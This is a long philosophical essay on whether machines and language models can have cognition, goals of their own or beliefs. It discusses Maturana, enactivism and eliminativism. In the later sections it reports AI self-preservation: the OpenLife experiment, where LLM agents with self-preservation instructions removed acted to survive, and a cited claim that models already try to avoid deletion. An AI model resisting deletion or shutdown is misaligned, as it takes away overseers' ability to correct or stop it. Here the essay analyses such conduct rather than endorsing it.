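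Maturana says people usually design systems in the first way, by building in their own description of the result, whereas genes and nervous systems work in the second way. He also thinks the terms "input" and "output" suit machines, because designers give those parts a role in some larger system. This fits the delivery robot, since an engineer chose what the mark on the map would stand for, but it fits a trained language model less well. The model's developers choose the layers and the training procedure, but nobody writes down what each weight should stand for, so the weights are more like the second team's books.

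To exclude machines, Maturana also has to claim that cognition is a biological phenomenon. He asserts this at the start of the 1970 essay and builds it into a definition. A system is cognitive if its organization allows it to act in ways that matter to its own maintenance, so all living things are cognitive, with or without a nervous system. He and Francisco Varela later called this kind of organization autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, and those components keep the network going and form its boundary. A living cell, for example, makes enzymes and a membrane, which sustain the reactions that produce more of both.

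By this definition, a bacterium that swims toward sugar is cognitive, and a chess program isn't, because its moves do nothing to keep it in existence. A programmer could accept this and reply that she meant something else when she said the program planned an attack. The definition counts against her only if planning itself requires self-maintenance, which needs an argument of its own. (Enactivists have offered one, which adds conditions about autonomy and precariousness.)

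Maturana says that a nervous system thinks when it interacts with some of its own internal states as if they were independent things. We can trace a reflex back to activity at the senses, while a chain of thought begins with a state of the nervous system itself. Thinking in this sense doesn't require language. He cites patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. The hemisphere that couldn't speak could still do things that an observer would call abstract thinking.

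Apart from the word "nervous", this definition concerns how a system is organized. If the delivery robot works out a route, stores it, and then checks it for closed corridors, it is interacting with one of its own states, much as the definition requires. Maturana could answer that only a nervous system can think, but that would repeat the biological claim. The definition is also easy to meet. If rain reminds a woman of a holiday in Wales, and that memory sets off another, she is thinking by Maturana's standard, even if none of these states gives her a reason for the next.

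### What a glider can survive

Cats and people are too complicated for anyone to list everything that could happen to them, but a system that meets Maturana's definition could be much simpler. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed one in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, that all update at once. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

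A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on. After four updates, it reappears one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves, but the pattern persists because each arrangement produces the next, roughly as an organism persists while its molecules are replaced. The surrounding cells must be off for this to work, so Beer counts them as part of the glider, as its boundary.

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer examined everything that a glider's immediate surroundings could do to it in one step. The 24 cells just outside its boundary can be on or off in 2^24, or 16,777,216, combinations. A glider alternates between two basic shapes, a wedge and a rocket, and Beer tried every combination on both. Of these combinations, 16,683,428 destroy the glider whichever shape it has. With the remaining 93,788, less than 0.6%, the glider survives in at least one of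 the two shapes, although it may head in a different direction.

A system's cognitive domain, in Maturana's terms, is the set of interactions it can undergo without losing its organization. Beer admits that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and offers "domain of interactions" as a more neutral term. A glider has 16 possible forms, counting rotations and mirror images, and its cognitive domain is a map of which surroundings turn one form into another. Beer sorts the survivable surroundings into six classes by the change they produce, and names each class after a colour. In two of the classes, the glider changes just as it would in an empty grid. A "brown" change reverses the glider's direction of travel.

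Beer works out which surroundings produce a brown change by starting from the form that has to result:

- One cell must stay off, although three of its neighbours inside the glider are on. Exactly three would bring it on, so a neighbour outside the glider must be on as well, making four.
- Similar reasoning shows that six of the surrounding cells must be off.
- Another six may be in any of four patterns.
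- The other eleven make no difference, so each can be on or off.

This gives 2^11 × 4, or 8,192, combinations.

The calculation uses only the glider's form, the surrounding cells and the update rule, so Beer never needed to say what any state of the glider stands for. The 8,192 combinations belong together only because of what they do to a glider, and don't form a category that we would find natural, such as food or predators. This illustrates Maturana's claim that a system's own structure determines which differences in its surroundings matter to it.

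This explains a glider's behaviour completely without representation, but a glider is an easy case because it responds only to adjacent cells. A cat that waits beside a hole for a mouse it can't see is responding to something absent, and this kind of behaviour leads people to talk about representation.

It also took more work to establish that a glider is autopoietic, which Beer still called a proposal in 2014. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), he later argued that gliders and two other simple patterns satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions about closure and boundaries, relative to the game's physics. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul then showed how a glider's limits of survival follow from its organization in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. If Beer is right, a pattern in a computer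 program can be autopoietic. It wouldn't be alive by Maturana's definition, which covers only autopoietic systems in physical space. Maturana's theory excludes today's computers because of how they are organized, but it doesn't exclude every possible machine, because he deliberately leaves open what an autopoietic system is made of.

### Winograd and Flores on computers

In 1986 the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, applied Maturana's ideas to computers in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Winograd was already known for SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. He and Flores argue that such a program can deal only with the objects and properties its programmers chose in advance. The programmers also set up the correspondence between its symbols and the blocks. If something happens that they didn't foresee,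 the program has no other means of dealing with it. An animal does, because a long history of interaction has shaped its body and nervous system to suit its surroundings. Maturana calls this process structural coupling.

In one of Winograd and Flores's examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told "yes", because there is water in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true by one definition of water but useless to a thirsty person. Winograd and Flores don't think a better definition would solve the problem, because what counts as water depends on what the speaker is trying to do. They also argue that speaking means taking on commitments, as people do when they make promises, and that a computer can't commit itself to anything.

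Winograd and Flores reach their conclusion about machines by adding to Maturana's argument about observers the premise that programmers fix a program's categories in advance. This was true of SHRDLU but is much less true of a neural network, whose weights come from training. Maturana defines structural coupling for any system whose structure can change while it remains the same kind of system, so a network in training appears to qualify. Winograd and Flores considered machines that would acquire their structure by learning, but they thought it very unlikely that anyone could build one with much intelligence. A current language model will usually understand that the question about the refrigerator concerns something to drink.

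A defender of Winograd and Flores could reply that the model's history has fitted it to text about refrigerators rather than to refrigerators, and that it is never thirsty. Those differences may be important, but they concern what the model has interacted with and whether anything matters to it, and they don't depend on who is describing it.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

If everything said is said by an observer, Maturana's own descriptions of nerve cells, closure and autopoiesis are an observer's too. Why, then, should closure be what really happens in the nervous system, and representation only something the observer adds?

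Maturana accepts that his theory is an observer's description. His starting point in *Biology of Language* is that all scientific statements depend on the observer, since they hold for anyone who can carry out the operations that produce them. He also thinks his theory can explain how observers like him arise. In his account, living systems come to coordinate their behaviour, some of them develop language, and some of those become observers by describing their own descriptions. Beer compares bringing the observer into science to taking out an enormous loan, which Maturana and Varela repay by explaining what an observer is. Maturana says we have to assume that something exists in which our interactions take place, but that we can't describe it as it is independently of us. He denies that this is solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

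These replies may make the theory consistent, since scientists who study the brain have to use their brains to do it. But the replies don't restore the contrast Maturana needs between how the brain works and how an observer describes it. If every scientific statement belongs to an observer's description, then "the cat's brain is a closed network" does too, just like "the cat's brain represents the bird", and we would have to judge both by the evidence.

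Maturana could instead contrast what happens inside a system with how the system relates to things outside it. Someone has to look at both sisters to discover that one is taller, but she would still be taller if nobody had ever looked. He is probably right that nobody will find representation by examining nerve cells alone, but it doesn't follow that the relation between the cells and the bird exists only for an observer.

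### Is the match there when nobody is looking?

The glider shows that a system's states can match events outside it without anyone's interpretation. Beer started with a glider of known form, put it in one of the survivable surroundings in an otherwise empty grid, and let the rule run. As long as the glider survived, its current form was enough to identify the whole sequence of classes of surroundings it had met. The form also affects what happens next, since any surroundings in the "blue" class turn a wedge but destroy a rocket. Even so, there is little reason to say the form represents the past, because nothing would count as an error about the past.

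The pilot's instruments are a better case for Maturana's critics. An altimeter's reading is supposed to change with the plane's height. If it sticks at 300 metres, the pilot may keep descending until he hits the ground. His safe landing depends on the connection between the dial and the plane's height, whether or not his friends are watching.

Maturana can agree with much of this. He says that what happens inside the plane counts as a flight only if the plane's structure matches its surroundings. He denies only that the match has any effect inside the cockpit, where the pilot reacts the same way to a stuck dial as to a working one with the same reading. That is correct, but it explains only what the pilot does with the controls. To explain why a pilot with a working dial lands and one with a stuck dial crashes, we also have to mention how the dial relates to the ground.

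Maturana would still say that the dial, or a nervous system, is in error only from someone's point of view. In *Cognition*, he describes an observer who sees a dog playing with a slipper and says the dog doesn't know what slippers are for. In another example, a teacher asks a student to measure the height of a tower with an altimeter. The student uses the instrument's length to work out the height by geometry, and the teacher fails him for not knowing physics. Maturana says that both the dog and the student behaved flawlessly. The dog was dealing with a toy and the student with a geometry problem, and their "mistakes" exist only relative to what someone else expected.

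The student is a convincing example because he did find the height of the tower, whereas the pilot with the stuck dial hasn't succeeded at some other task. Maturana's theory can account for the crash, because he holds that an organism either fits its surroundings or disintegrates. But this doesn't explain mistakes that organisms survive. A woman who is wrong about the time of her train can miss it, check the timetable and correct herself. Maturana could say she is then acting as an observer of her own behaviour. This is less plausible for a cat that jumps at a ledge, falls short and jumps harder the next time.

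The cat lands below the ledge whether or not anyone is watching. But calling the jump a failure assumes that the cat was trying to reach the ledge, and Maturana would say that this goal is also part of our description. He holds that living systems aren't directed toward goals and pass from one state to the next as their structure determines. His critics therefore need to show that the cat has a goal of its own.

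## Must a system maintain itself to have goals of its own?

A cat that jumps at a ledge and falls short has failed only if it was trying to reach the ledge, and Maturana thought that such goals belong to our descriptions of animals. Some who took up his biology disagree, including his former collaborator Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. They hold that a living thing has goals of its own because it must keep itself in existence, so events can go well or badly for it even if nobody is watching. They call their view enactivism, a name also used for other views, some of which put much less weight on life. If they are right, a machine that doesn't maintain itself has no goals of its own, however well it pursues the ones we give it.

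### What enactivists add to Maturana

Maturana and the enactivists both start from a loop between sensing and moving, in which nobody can say which came first. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, explain where the two sides disagree. Maturana studies living things as we would study a river or a flash of lightning, neither of which has purposes. Enactivists follow the philosopher Hans Jonas in arguing that we know life from the inside, because we are alive. We experience ourselves as having purposes and caring how things turn out, and enactivists see no reason to assume that other organisms lack all of this.

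Thompson calls a system autonomous if it determines its own behaviour. His examples include a living cell, an ant colony and a human being. A cash machine isn't autonomous, because people designed it and control it from outside. If it hands out sixty euros instead of fifty, that is a mistake by the bank's standards, but nothing has gone wrong for the machine.

Maturana wouldn't have used self-determination to separate a cell from a bank machine, because he thought that the structure of every physical system determines its changes. Villalobos and Ward point out that he illustrated this with push-button machines. Thompson therefore needs some other way to separate the two, and enactivists have proposed several further conditions.

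### A bacterium in search of sugar

Thompson describes bacteria that tumble about in water until they happen to face towards more sugar, and then swim forward. This behaviour illustrates the main terms that enactivists use.

A bacterium has operational closure because each of its processes depends on others in the same cell and helps to make others possible. Some patterns in the Game of Life, such as gliders, arguably have closure too, but few people think a glider wants anything. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness. A process is precarious if it would stop or run down without the rest of the network, because nothing outside the network would keep it going. A bacterium's membrane is precarious because it falls apart once the cell stops repairing it.

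A system could be precarious and do nothing about it. Di Paolo's next condition, adaptivity, requires the system to respond to trends in its own state and surroundings. When a trend is moving it toward the limits of what it can survive, it must change how it interacts with its surroundings in a way that tends to keep it within those limits. A bacterium that changes direction when sugar becomes scarce is a plausible example.

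Thompson adds that sugar is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. Sense-making is the enactivist term for how things come to matter to an organism because of how they affect its survival.

Suppose a chemist adds a substance that activates a bacterium's sugar sensors but that the bacterium can't digest. The bacterium swims toward the substance and gains nothing. Enactivists can say that this is the bacterium's own mistake, the kind of error Maturana's critics were looking for, because the standard it falls short of is its own survival.

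### Circles and candles

Villalobos and Ward doubt that closure can make a system directed toward anything. Unlike an arrow, a circle has no starting point and points nowhere, and they argue that the loop between an animal's senses and its movements is like a circle. We say that the animal is directed toward its surroundings because we observe the loop from those surroundings. Something other than closure would have to make this direction a fact about the animal.

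Enactivists also appeal to the way an organism responds to some things and ignores others, as when the bacterium responds to sugar. But a candle flame is selective too, since it needs oxygen and is unaffected by argon, and we don't conclude that it seeks or values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward allow that closure and selective response might produce goals together, although neither does alone. They ask enactivists to explain why the combination would produce goals.

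Precariousness doesn't obviously exclude the flame, because the flame's heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it. If the flame goes out, the supply of fuel stops. Adaptivity excludes it more clearly, since a flame short of oxygen shrinks and dies, whereas a bacterium short of sugar does something that tends to improve its situation. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but set it aside, so their candle example is a weaker objection to Di Paolo's version of enactivism than to Thompson's.

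Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raised a separate difficulty for adaptivity in *Strange (mental) machines*, presented at an artificial-life conference in 2025. An adaptive organism supposedly evaluates its own state. If a physical change in the organism does the evaluating, it seems that something must evaluate that change, and so on without end. If the series ends with a blind mechanism, it is unclear why we should call what it does evaluation, or think that a mind is involved.

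The best reply is probably to accept that the mechanism is blind. The bacterium's chemistry can respond to a fall in sugar without anything inside the cell interpreting the result, and the response counts as evaluation because of its role in keeping the cell alive. This stops the regress, but it also means that a machine could evaluate things in much the same way if its own survival depended on how it responded.

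### A Turing machine that closes on itself

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that an ordinary computer can meet most of the enactivists' conditions. They begin with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator is in another, the circuit is open. Cold air in the first house makes the second house warmer, but that warmth doesn't affect the sensor. If both parts are in the same house, the radiator warms the air and the air affects the sensor, so the circuit is closed and the air works like a second wire between the two parts.

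Once the circuit is closed, it has no natural beginning or end. We call the sensor the input because we care about the room's temperature. Someone who cared about the wiring could just as well call the sensor the output and the radiator the input, since the radiator receives a signal through the wire.

They then apply this to a Turing machine, a device that Alan Turing described in 1936 as a model of a person calculating on paper. It has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a table of rules for what to do with each symbol. The psychologist Andrew Wells suggested treating the tape as the machine's surroundings, like the person's paper. What the machine reads affects what it writes and where it moves, which in turn affect what it reads next. This forms a closed circuit, like the thermostat in a single house. To open the circuit, an engineer would have to make the machine read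 one tape and write on another.

Villalobos and Dewhurst think that a physical Turing machine is also self-determining. A "0" on the tape might make one machine write "1" and move up, while another leaves the "0" alone and moves down. How each machine is built determines its response and what counts as a symbol for it. For example, marks that are too faint have no effect on a machine that reads with a light-sensitive plate.

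These results mainly show how weak the two conditions are. The thermostat's radiator affects its sensor but doesn't keep it in existence, whereas a bacterium's enzymes do keep its membrane in existence. Di Paolo and Thompson also use a thermostat to distinguish these relations. If you change its target temperature, it regulates the room differently, but if you unplug it, it stops regulating altogether. They count only the second kind of dependence as enabling, and a precarious system needs a closed loop of enabling relations. The wall socket isn't part of such a loop, because nothing the thermostat does keeps the electricity on.

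Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that powers its computations with chemical energy and uses those computations to find more of it. They say that this machine would be precarious to some degree, "or something close to that", and they know of nothing about computation that would rule it out. Computers usually have a reliable power supply and work on problems that matter to us because we choose to set them up that way.

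They acknowledge that they have suggested a precarious computer is conceivable but have not proved that it would be precarious in the full sense enactivists intend. They also leave aside how goals and norms are supposed to follow from precariousness. They add that enactivists may have other reasons for denying that computers are cognitive, including the view that cognition involves experience.

### Three tests for a language model

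In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply enactivist standards to language models, using the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. In the table, a "norm" is a standard by which things can go well or badly.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces, or at least sustains, itself as something distinct from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | People build it, run it and maintain it |
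| Normativity: what the system needs in order to continue sets its norms | Sugar keeps it going and poisons damage it | Its developers choose the standard that training applies |
| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings | It steers itself toward the sugar | It waits for a prompt, but its own output then guides what it writes next |

The third condition separates acting from merely benefiting. A nurse may do exactly what a patient's health requires, but the patient isn't the one acting.

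Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model clearly fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They find it hard even to say what to test for individuality. The weights stay the same whatever the model writes, and the hardware would run just as well processing something else or nothing at all. The model also loses nothing if its answer is bad. They think it partly meets the third condition because it reads its own output as it writes, which gives it some influence over its own course. Programs that give it a memory, tools and a plan increase that influence.

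One of Barandiaran and Almendros's reasons concerning normativity is that a model can often find its errors when asked but never notices them otherwise. This reason is weaker now, because models trained to reason in writing often go back and correct a step without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss such models, and they can answer that training gave them this habit and that the model still has no stake in being right. That is a fair answer, but it means that no amount of self-correction would count as evidence of norms.

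Language models' failure to meet the third condition also looks temporary. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that language models wait for prompts only because engineers designed them to, and that developers are already connecting AI systems to programs that run continuously and monitor their surroundings. So the case against machine agency rests mostly on individuality and normativity.

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata", or libraries that talk, rather than agents. They distinguish an action, whose purpose comes from the one who performs it, from an operation, whose purpose comes from outside. They use "task" for anything that could be either. A calculator and a schoolchild can both do the task of adding 5 and 7, but only the child performs an action. Language models can do an enormous range of tasks because they learned from text that people wrote for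 their own purposes, and the text retains the structure of those purposes. They think people who dismiss them as mere statistics underestimate what the models can do and how far they may change human life.

### Jaeger on algorithmic mimicry

The biologist Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further. He thinks "AI agent" is a misnomer and the whole field would be better named "algorithmic mimicry". His argument starts from the idea that organisms manufacture themselves. An organism's first goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm always works on behalf of someone else, such as the programmer who wrote it or the company that chose its training data. He thinks this is true even of a language model, whose task of completing text is so general that we can easily forget somebody set it.

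Jaeger also responds to the candle example by distinguishing flames from cells. Flames and hurricanes last as long as energy flows through them. A cell uses some of the energy flowing through it to build structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct the flow of energy to build more of the same structures. In his terms, the cell builds constraints that build further constraints, and a flame does nothing comparable.

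Jaeger doubts that a program would gain goals of its own by being put into a robot. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that any program can run on the same computer, and a robot's program doesn't manufacture the processor it runs on. A cell has no such separation. The molecules that read its genes are themselves made by reading genes, and they fold into working shapes only under conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger accepts that a computer could simulate a self-producing system, but he thinks the simulation would almost certainly lack some of the abilities of a living one.

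Robots and cells do differ in this way, but it is less clear why the difference should determine which systems have goals. If the robot's program has to find electricity to keep its processor running, its software and hardware depend on each other to keep working, though neither makes the other. Jaeger needs to explain why a system must make its own parts, rather than just keep them working, before anything can matter to it.

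### Why should goals come only from self-maintenance?

Natural selection is another possible source of norms. A bacterium's ancestors survived partly because their sensors led them to food, so we can say that the sensors are for finding food and have failed when they lead to something indigestible. Millikan uses this kind of function to explain misrepresentation, and radical enactivists also derive norms from evolutionary history. Natural selection, like self-maintenance, makes the bacterium's mistake independent of any observer.

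The two accounts disagree about salmon. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to breed and die soon afterwards. If a salmon's goals all came from maintaining itself, the journey would be a disaster for it, but breeding seems to be as much its own goal as eating. Jaeger notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves, and says that most do so to the benefit of their offspring and relatives. But that explanation relies on natural selection, and it gives the salmon a goal that self-maintenance can't account for.

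The selection account has an awkward case too. If some molecules in a pond happened to form an exact copy of a living bacterium, it would have no ancestors, so nothing would have selected its sensors for anything. But it would swim toward sugar and die without it, and it seems odd to say that sugar couldn't be good for it until it had descendants. Enactivists explain this case better, so perhaps there is more than one way to have a goal.

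People's goals are even harder to explain by self-maintenance. Someone on a hunger strike may be single-mindedly pursuing her own goal while her body wastes away. Barandiaran and Almendros can account for this because they think a person maintains an identity as well as a body. In their view, her habits sustain one another as she exercises them, and her goals come from preserving who she is. This is plausible, but it means metabolism doesn't have to be the source of every norm. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why a machine couldn't also have habits that sustain one another.

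A language model in ordinary use doesn't have goals of its own in the required sense, since nothing it writes changes its weights. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries out actions and learns which ones bring more reward, what the model writes does help determine its later weights, but developers choose what to reward. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. They think a system trained only on examples labelled by people can't evaluate its own behaviour and has no standards of its own. They think reinforcement learning resembles enactivism more closely, but they warn against treating the two as equivalent.

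Suppose our delivery robot learns in this way, with a reward for every parcel it delivers. After enough practice, it can tell halfway down a corridor that the delivery is going badly, and turn back. It is then evaluating its own progress, although an engineer chose what counts as progress.

A goal that an engineer gave a robot may still be the robot's own. A woman may hate being late because her parents drilled punctuality into her, but the goal is hers now. An enactivist could reply that if the engineer reversed the reward, the robot would learn to avoid delivering parcels and nothing would have gone wrong for it, whereas a bacterium that learned to avoid sugar would starve. This explains well what is special about survival. However, the woman could also stop caring about punctuality without any harm to herself, and it would still have been her goal while she had it.

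Punctuality seems to be her own goal because it fits with other things she wants, and because she can weigh it against them and change her mind. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give a partly similar account of agency that deliberately doesn't require an agent to be alive or conscious. On their account, what an agent does always depends on its surroundings, the range of things it can do, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals change these factors in turn. They judged that the language models of 2024 weren't agents yet, but thought that a model with a suitable memory and tools might become one.

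They also say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves without being authentic in the way agents are, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have learned. So the bacterium, the enactivists' standard example of an agent, fails this test, and a machine could in principle pass it. The two sides partly mean different things by "agent". One sense involves having something at stake, as a bacterium does. The other involves control over one's own responses, which a bacterium has little of and a well-designed robot might have even with nothing at stake.

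### Machines that have to stay alive

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models something at stake. Each agent was a program that gave a language model a memory, tools, internet access and a monthly budget. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent counted as dead if its budget ran out. The researchers removed standing instructions that discouraged self-preservation and ran six agents for about twelve weeks without assigning them any tasks.

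The system woke the first agent every five minutes, at a few cents each time, which used up most of a day's budget by morning. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself "sami" and rewrote the file that describes it, adding a message for its next self to read on waking. Later, when the agents' mass posting online attracted little interest, they turned to writing that only they could produce and to building relationships. The group also reports a first small success in earning money from outside.

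These agents changed what they did when their budgets fell, which resembles adaptivity. Their precariousness is much less convincing. An agent "dies" under an accounting rule when its budget runs out, but its files and the model's weights are still on a disk, and the researchers could top up the account and restart it. The researchers also lengthened the waking interval that was draining sami's budget, created the agents' accounts and repaired failures. They say the agents could have learned that they were part of an experiment in artificial life. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created life or full autonomy.

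Nor would an agent's efforts to survive show by themselves that survival was its basic goal. *Against Coercion* argues that any system with long-term goals must keep track of whether it will continue to operate, since it can't achieve them otherwise, and that current language models already try to some extent to avoid deletion. In that case the goals come first and self-preservation is a means to them. Enactivists believe the reverse, that an organism has goals because it has to preserve itself. Two systems could resist being switched off in exactly the same way, one for each reason. (A language model might also do it because it learned from people who write about not wanting to die.)

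A robot that had to keep itself powered and repaired would be a much better candidate for having goals of its own. Keeping itself powered might not be enough, because a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when someone charges it, while most cells that run out of energy soon fall apart. But being able to stop and restart can't by itself disqualify the robot, since some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity. The robot would come closer if it also replaced its own worn parts and changed its behaviour whenever power or parts ran short, because its activity would then maintain the body that made the activity possible.

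Enactivists disagree about how to classify such a robot. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), strong enactivists tie autonomy to metabolism and so tend to deny that present-day machines have it, while "soft" enactivists allow artificial forms of self-maintenance that don't copy biology. The soft view seems easier to defend, because closure, precariousness and adaptivity are conditions on how a system is organized, and none of them requires cells. To exclude the robot, an enactivist would need to add a condition, such as that a system must make its own parts from raw materials, and explain why having goals depends on it.

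If the robot does qualify, it has at least one goal of its own, which is to keep running. It might deliver parcels only because the office charges its battery in return, much as a person might work at a job she doesn't care about. An ordinary delivery robot, which relies on people for power and repairs, may have no goals of its own by the enactivists' standard, but it could still compare two corridors and take the shorter one.

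## Should the vocabulary be given up for brains as well as machines?

Most arguments about machines assume that people have beliefs and desires, but eliminativists don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines their view as the claim that common sense is badly mistaken about the mind, and that at least some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about, and perhaps all of them, don't exist. If they are right about wanting, it is false that the robot wants the parcel in room 12, and it would be just as false of a postman. Lycan notes that nobody accepts eliminativism without qualification, and that even its best-known supporters treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

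### Everyday psychology as a theory

We often explain what people do by what they believe and want. A woman set her alarm for seven, for example, because she wanted to catch a train and believed she would otherwise oversleep. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) thinks such explanations rely on rough laws that everyone knows without having studied them. One is that people do what they believe will get them what they want, if they are able to and have no conflicting desires or better methods. Another is that anyone who fears something wants it not to happen. He calls the collection of these laws folk psychology, and argues that it is an empirical theory that could turn out to be false.

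He compares its laws with those of physics:

- If a quantity μ of gas has pressure *P* and volume *V*, then, barring very high pressure or density, its temperature is *PV*/μ*R*, where *R* is a constant.
- If someone believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that *q*.

The gas law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, and the law about belief relies on logical relations between propositions. Churchland uses this comparison to answer philosophers who say that folk psychology can't be refuted because it describes how a rational person ought to think. Relying on logic doesn't make the law about belief a set of standards, he argues, just as relying on arithmetic doesn't make the gas law one. He thinks we just happen to value the pattern that the law about belief describes.

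He also thinks introspection can't settle the matter, because a woman who looks inward and finds beliefs is applying the theory to herself. She may be certain of what she finds, but people were once just as certain that they saw a sphere of stars turning around them every day.

Churchland then argues that the theory has a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. It has special trouble with learning, which it treats as storing and rearranging beliefs, because a baby must first learn how to form and store beliefs. The theory also applies to fewer things than it once did. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and meant it literally. He says we explain even human behaviour hardly any better in these terms than Sophocles did. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience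 also fit together into a single account of our species, and he sees no sign that beliefs and desires will fit into it. He concludes only that we should take seriously the possibility that the theory will be eliminated.

### How much does successful prediction count for?

Churchland accepts the obvious objection that folk psychology works, since ordinary people explain and predict one another with remarkable success. But he points out that alchemy also worked up to a point, even though its theory was false. Alchemists thought that spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur" gave metals their shine and made them melt, and they could control some of the changes they studied. He thinks they owed this control more to craft learned from a master than to their theory.

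Churchland uses the same story against functionalism. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" was a functional state. Anything that shines, melts when heated and combines with other matter of the same kind would be in that state, whatever its atoms were like. Chemistry could then never have refuted alchemy. Churchland thinks functionalists protect belief and desire in the same way. But Lewis's version of functionalism doesn't protect them, because he would have to agree that there are no beliefs if most of the platitudes about belief turned out to be false.

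Churchland's charge of failure is weaker than it looks. A fielder's beliefs explain why he is running for the ball instead of sitting in the stands. They don't explain how his legs carry him there, but nobody uses them for that, so this isn't much of a failure. The charge of stagnation also leaves out probability and decision theory, which replaced "she believes it will rain" with a degree of belief and made the law about wanting and doing precise enough to calculate with. Smolin and Wilder's formula for language models belongs to this tradition. Churchland could reply that decision theory describes ideal choosers, and that psychologists have found many ways people depart from it. That is true, but finding and measuring those departures is itself active research on the theory.

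(Other critics, among them Bennett and Hacker, deny that everyday psychology is a theory in the first place.)

### Does denying belief refute itself?

A popular objection is that eliminativists can't state their view. A sentence is only noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If there are no beliefs or intentions, then "there are no beliefs" is also noise, so it can't be true.

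Churchland answers with a parallel he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought a substance called vital spirit distinguished the living from the dead. A believer could have argued that if a sceptic were right, the sceptic would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would mean nothing. This argument fails because it assumes the theory the sceptic rejects. The objection about belief likewise assumes that words get their meaning from beliefs and intentions, and an eliminativist will reject that theory of meaning too.

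This shows that eliminativism isn't a plain contradiction, but it leaves open what a person is doing when she asserts something, if she isn't expressing a belief. Churchland sketches a possible answer. Future neuroscientists might describe a brain's state as a solid figure in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence the person would agree to would then be a one-dimensional projection of that figure, somewhat as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. The sentence would carry enough information to be worth saying, but would leave out most of what matters to how the brain works.

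He also imagines implants that would join people's brains directly. By his estimate, the cable of fibres between our two cerebral hemispheres can carry at least 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People connected like that might stop talking altogether. He presents these ideas as speculation, meant to make it easier to imagine life without beliefs. Until a replacement theory exists, an eliminativist has nothing to put in place of "she thought the train left at 9:15" when explaining why a woman ran. Churchland doesn't ask anyone to stop talking this way in the meantime, and he says everyday talk might go on as before even if the new theory arrived.

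### Mrs. T and the president

Stephen Stich made a narrower complaint in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), arguing that belief is too vague and changeable a notion to use in a science of the mind. His best-known example is Mrs. T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she would answer that he was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was.

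Stich thought that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say the same words. When Mrs. T says that McKinley was assassinated, her state is similar to ours in producing the sentence but dissimilar in almost everything else it does. How much similarity we require depends on the conversation. A nurse checking whether Mrs. T can still recall a school lesson might say that she believes it, and a historian would say that she doesn't. Stich concluded that psychologists would do better to describe inner states by their form and their effects on one another, and leave out what they are about. He later became much less confident that anything definite follows from this about whether beliefs exist.

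The example fits language models well, since a model can produce a correct sentence in one conversation and fail to draw its simplest consequence in another. On Stich's account, asking whether the model *really* believes the sentence may be no more useful than asking whether Mrs. T believes hers. Once we have listed which consequences the model draws, there is on this account no further fact about what it believes.

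### Two ways to keep an engine steady

One could give up talk of beliefs but keep talk of representations, as Churchland did when he later described brains as representing the world in patterns of activity across many neurons. Other critics object to representation instead, and their favourite example is the centrifugal governor, a device that regulated the speed of steam engines.

A steam engine driving looms has to turn at a steady speed, although the load and the steam pressure keep changing. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder described two devices that could do the job. One of them, the computational governor, is imaginary. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, moves the valve, and starts again. It works by operating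 on internal numbers that stand for speed and pressure.

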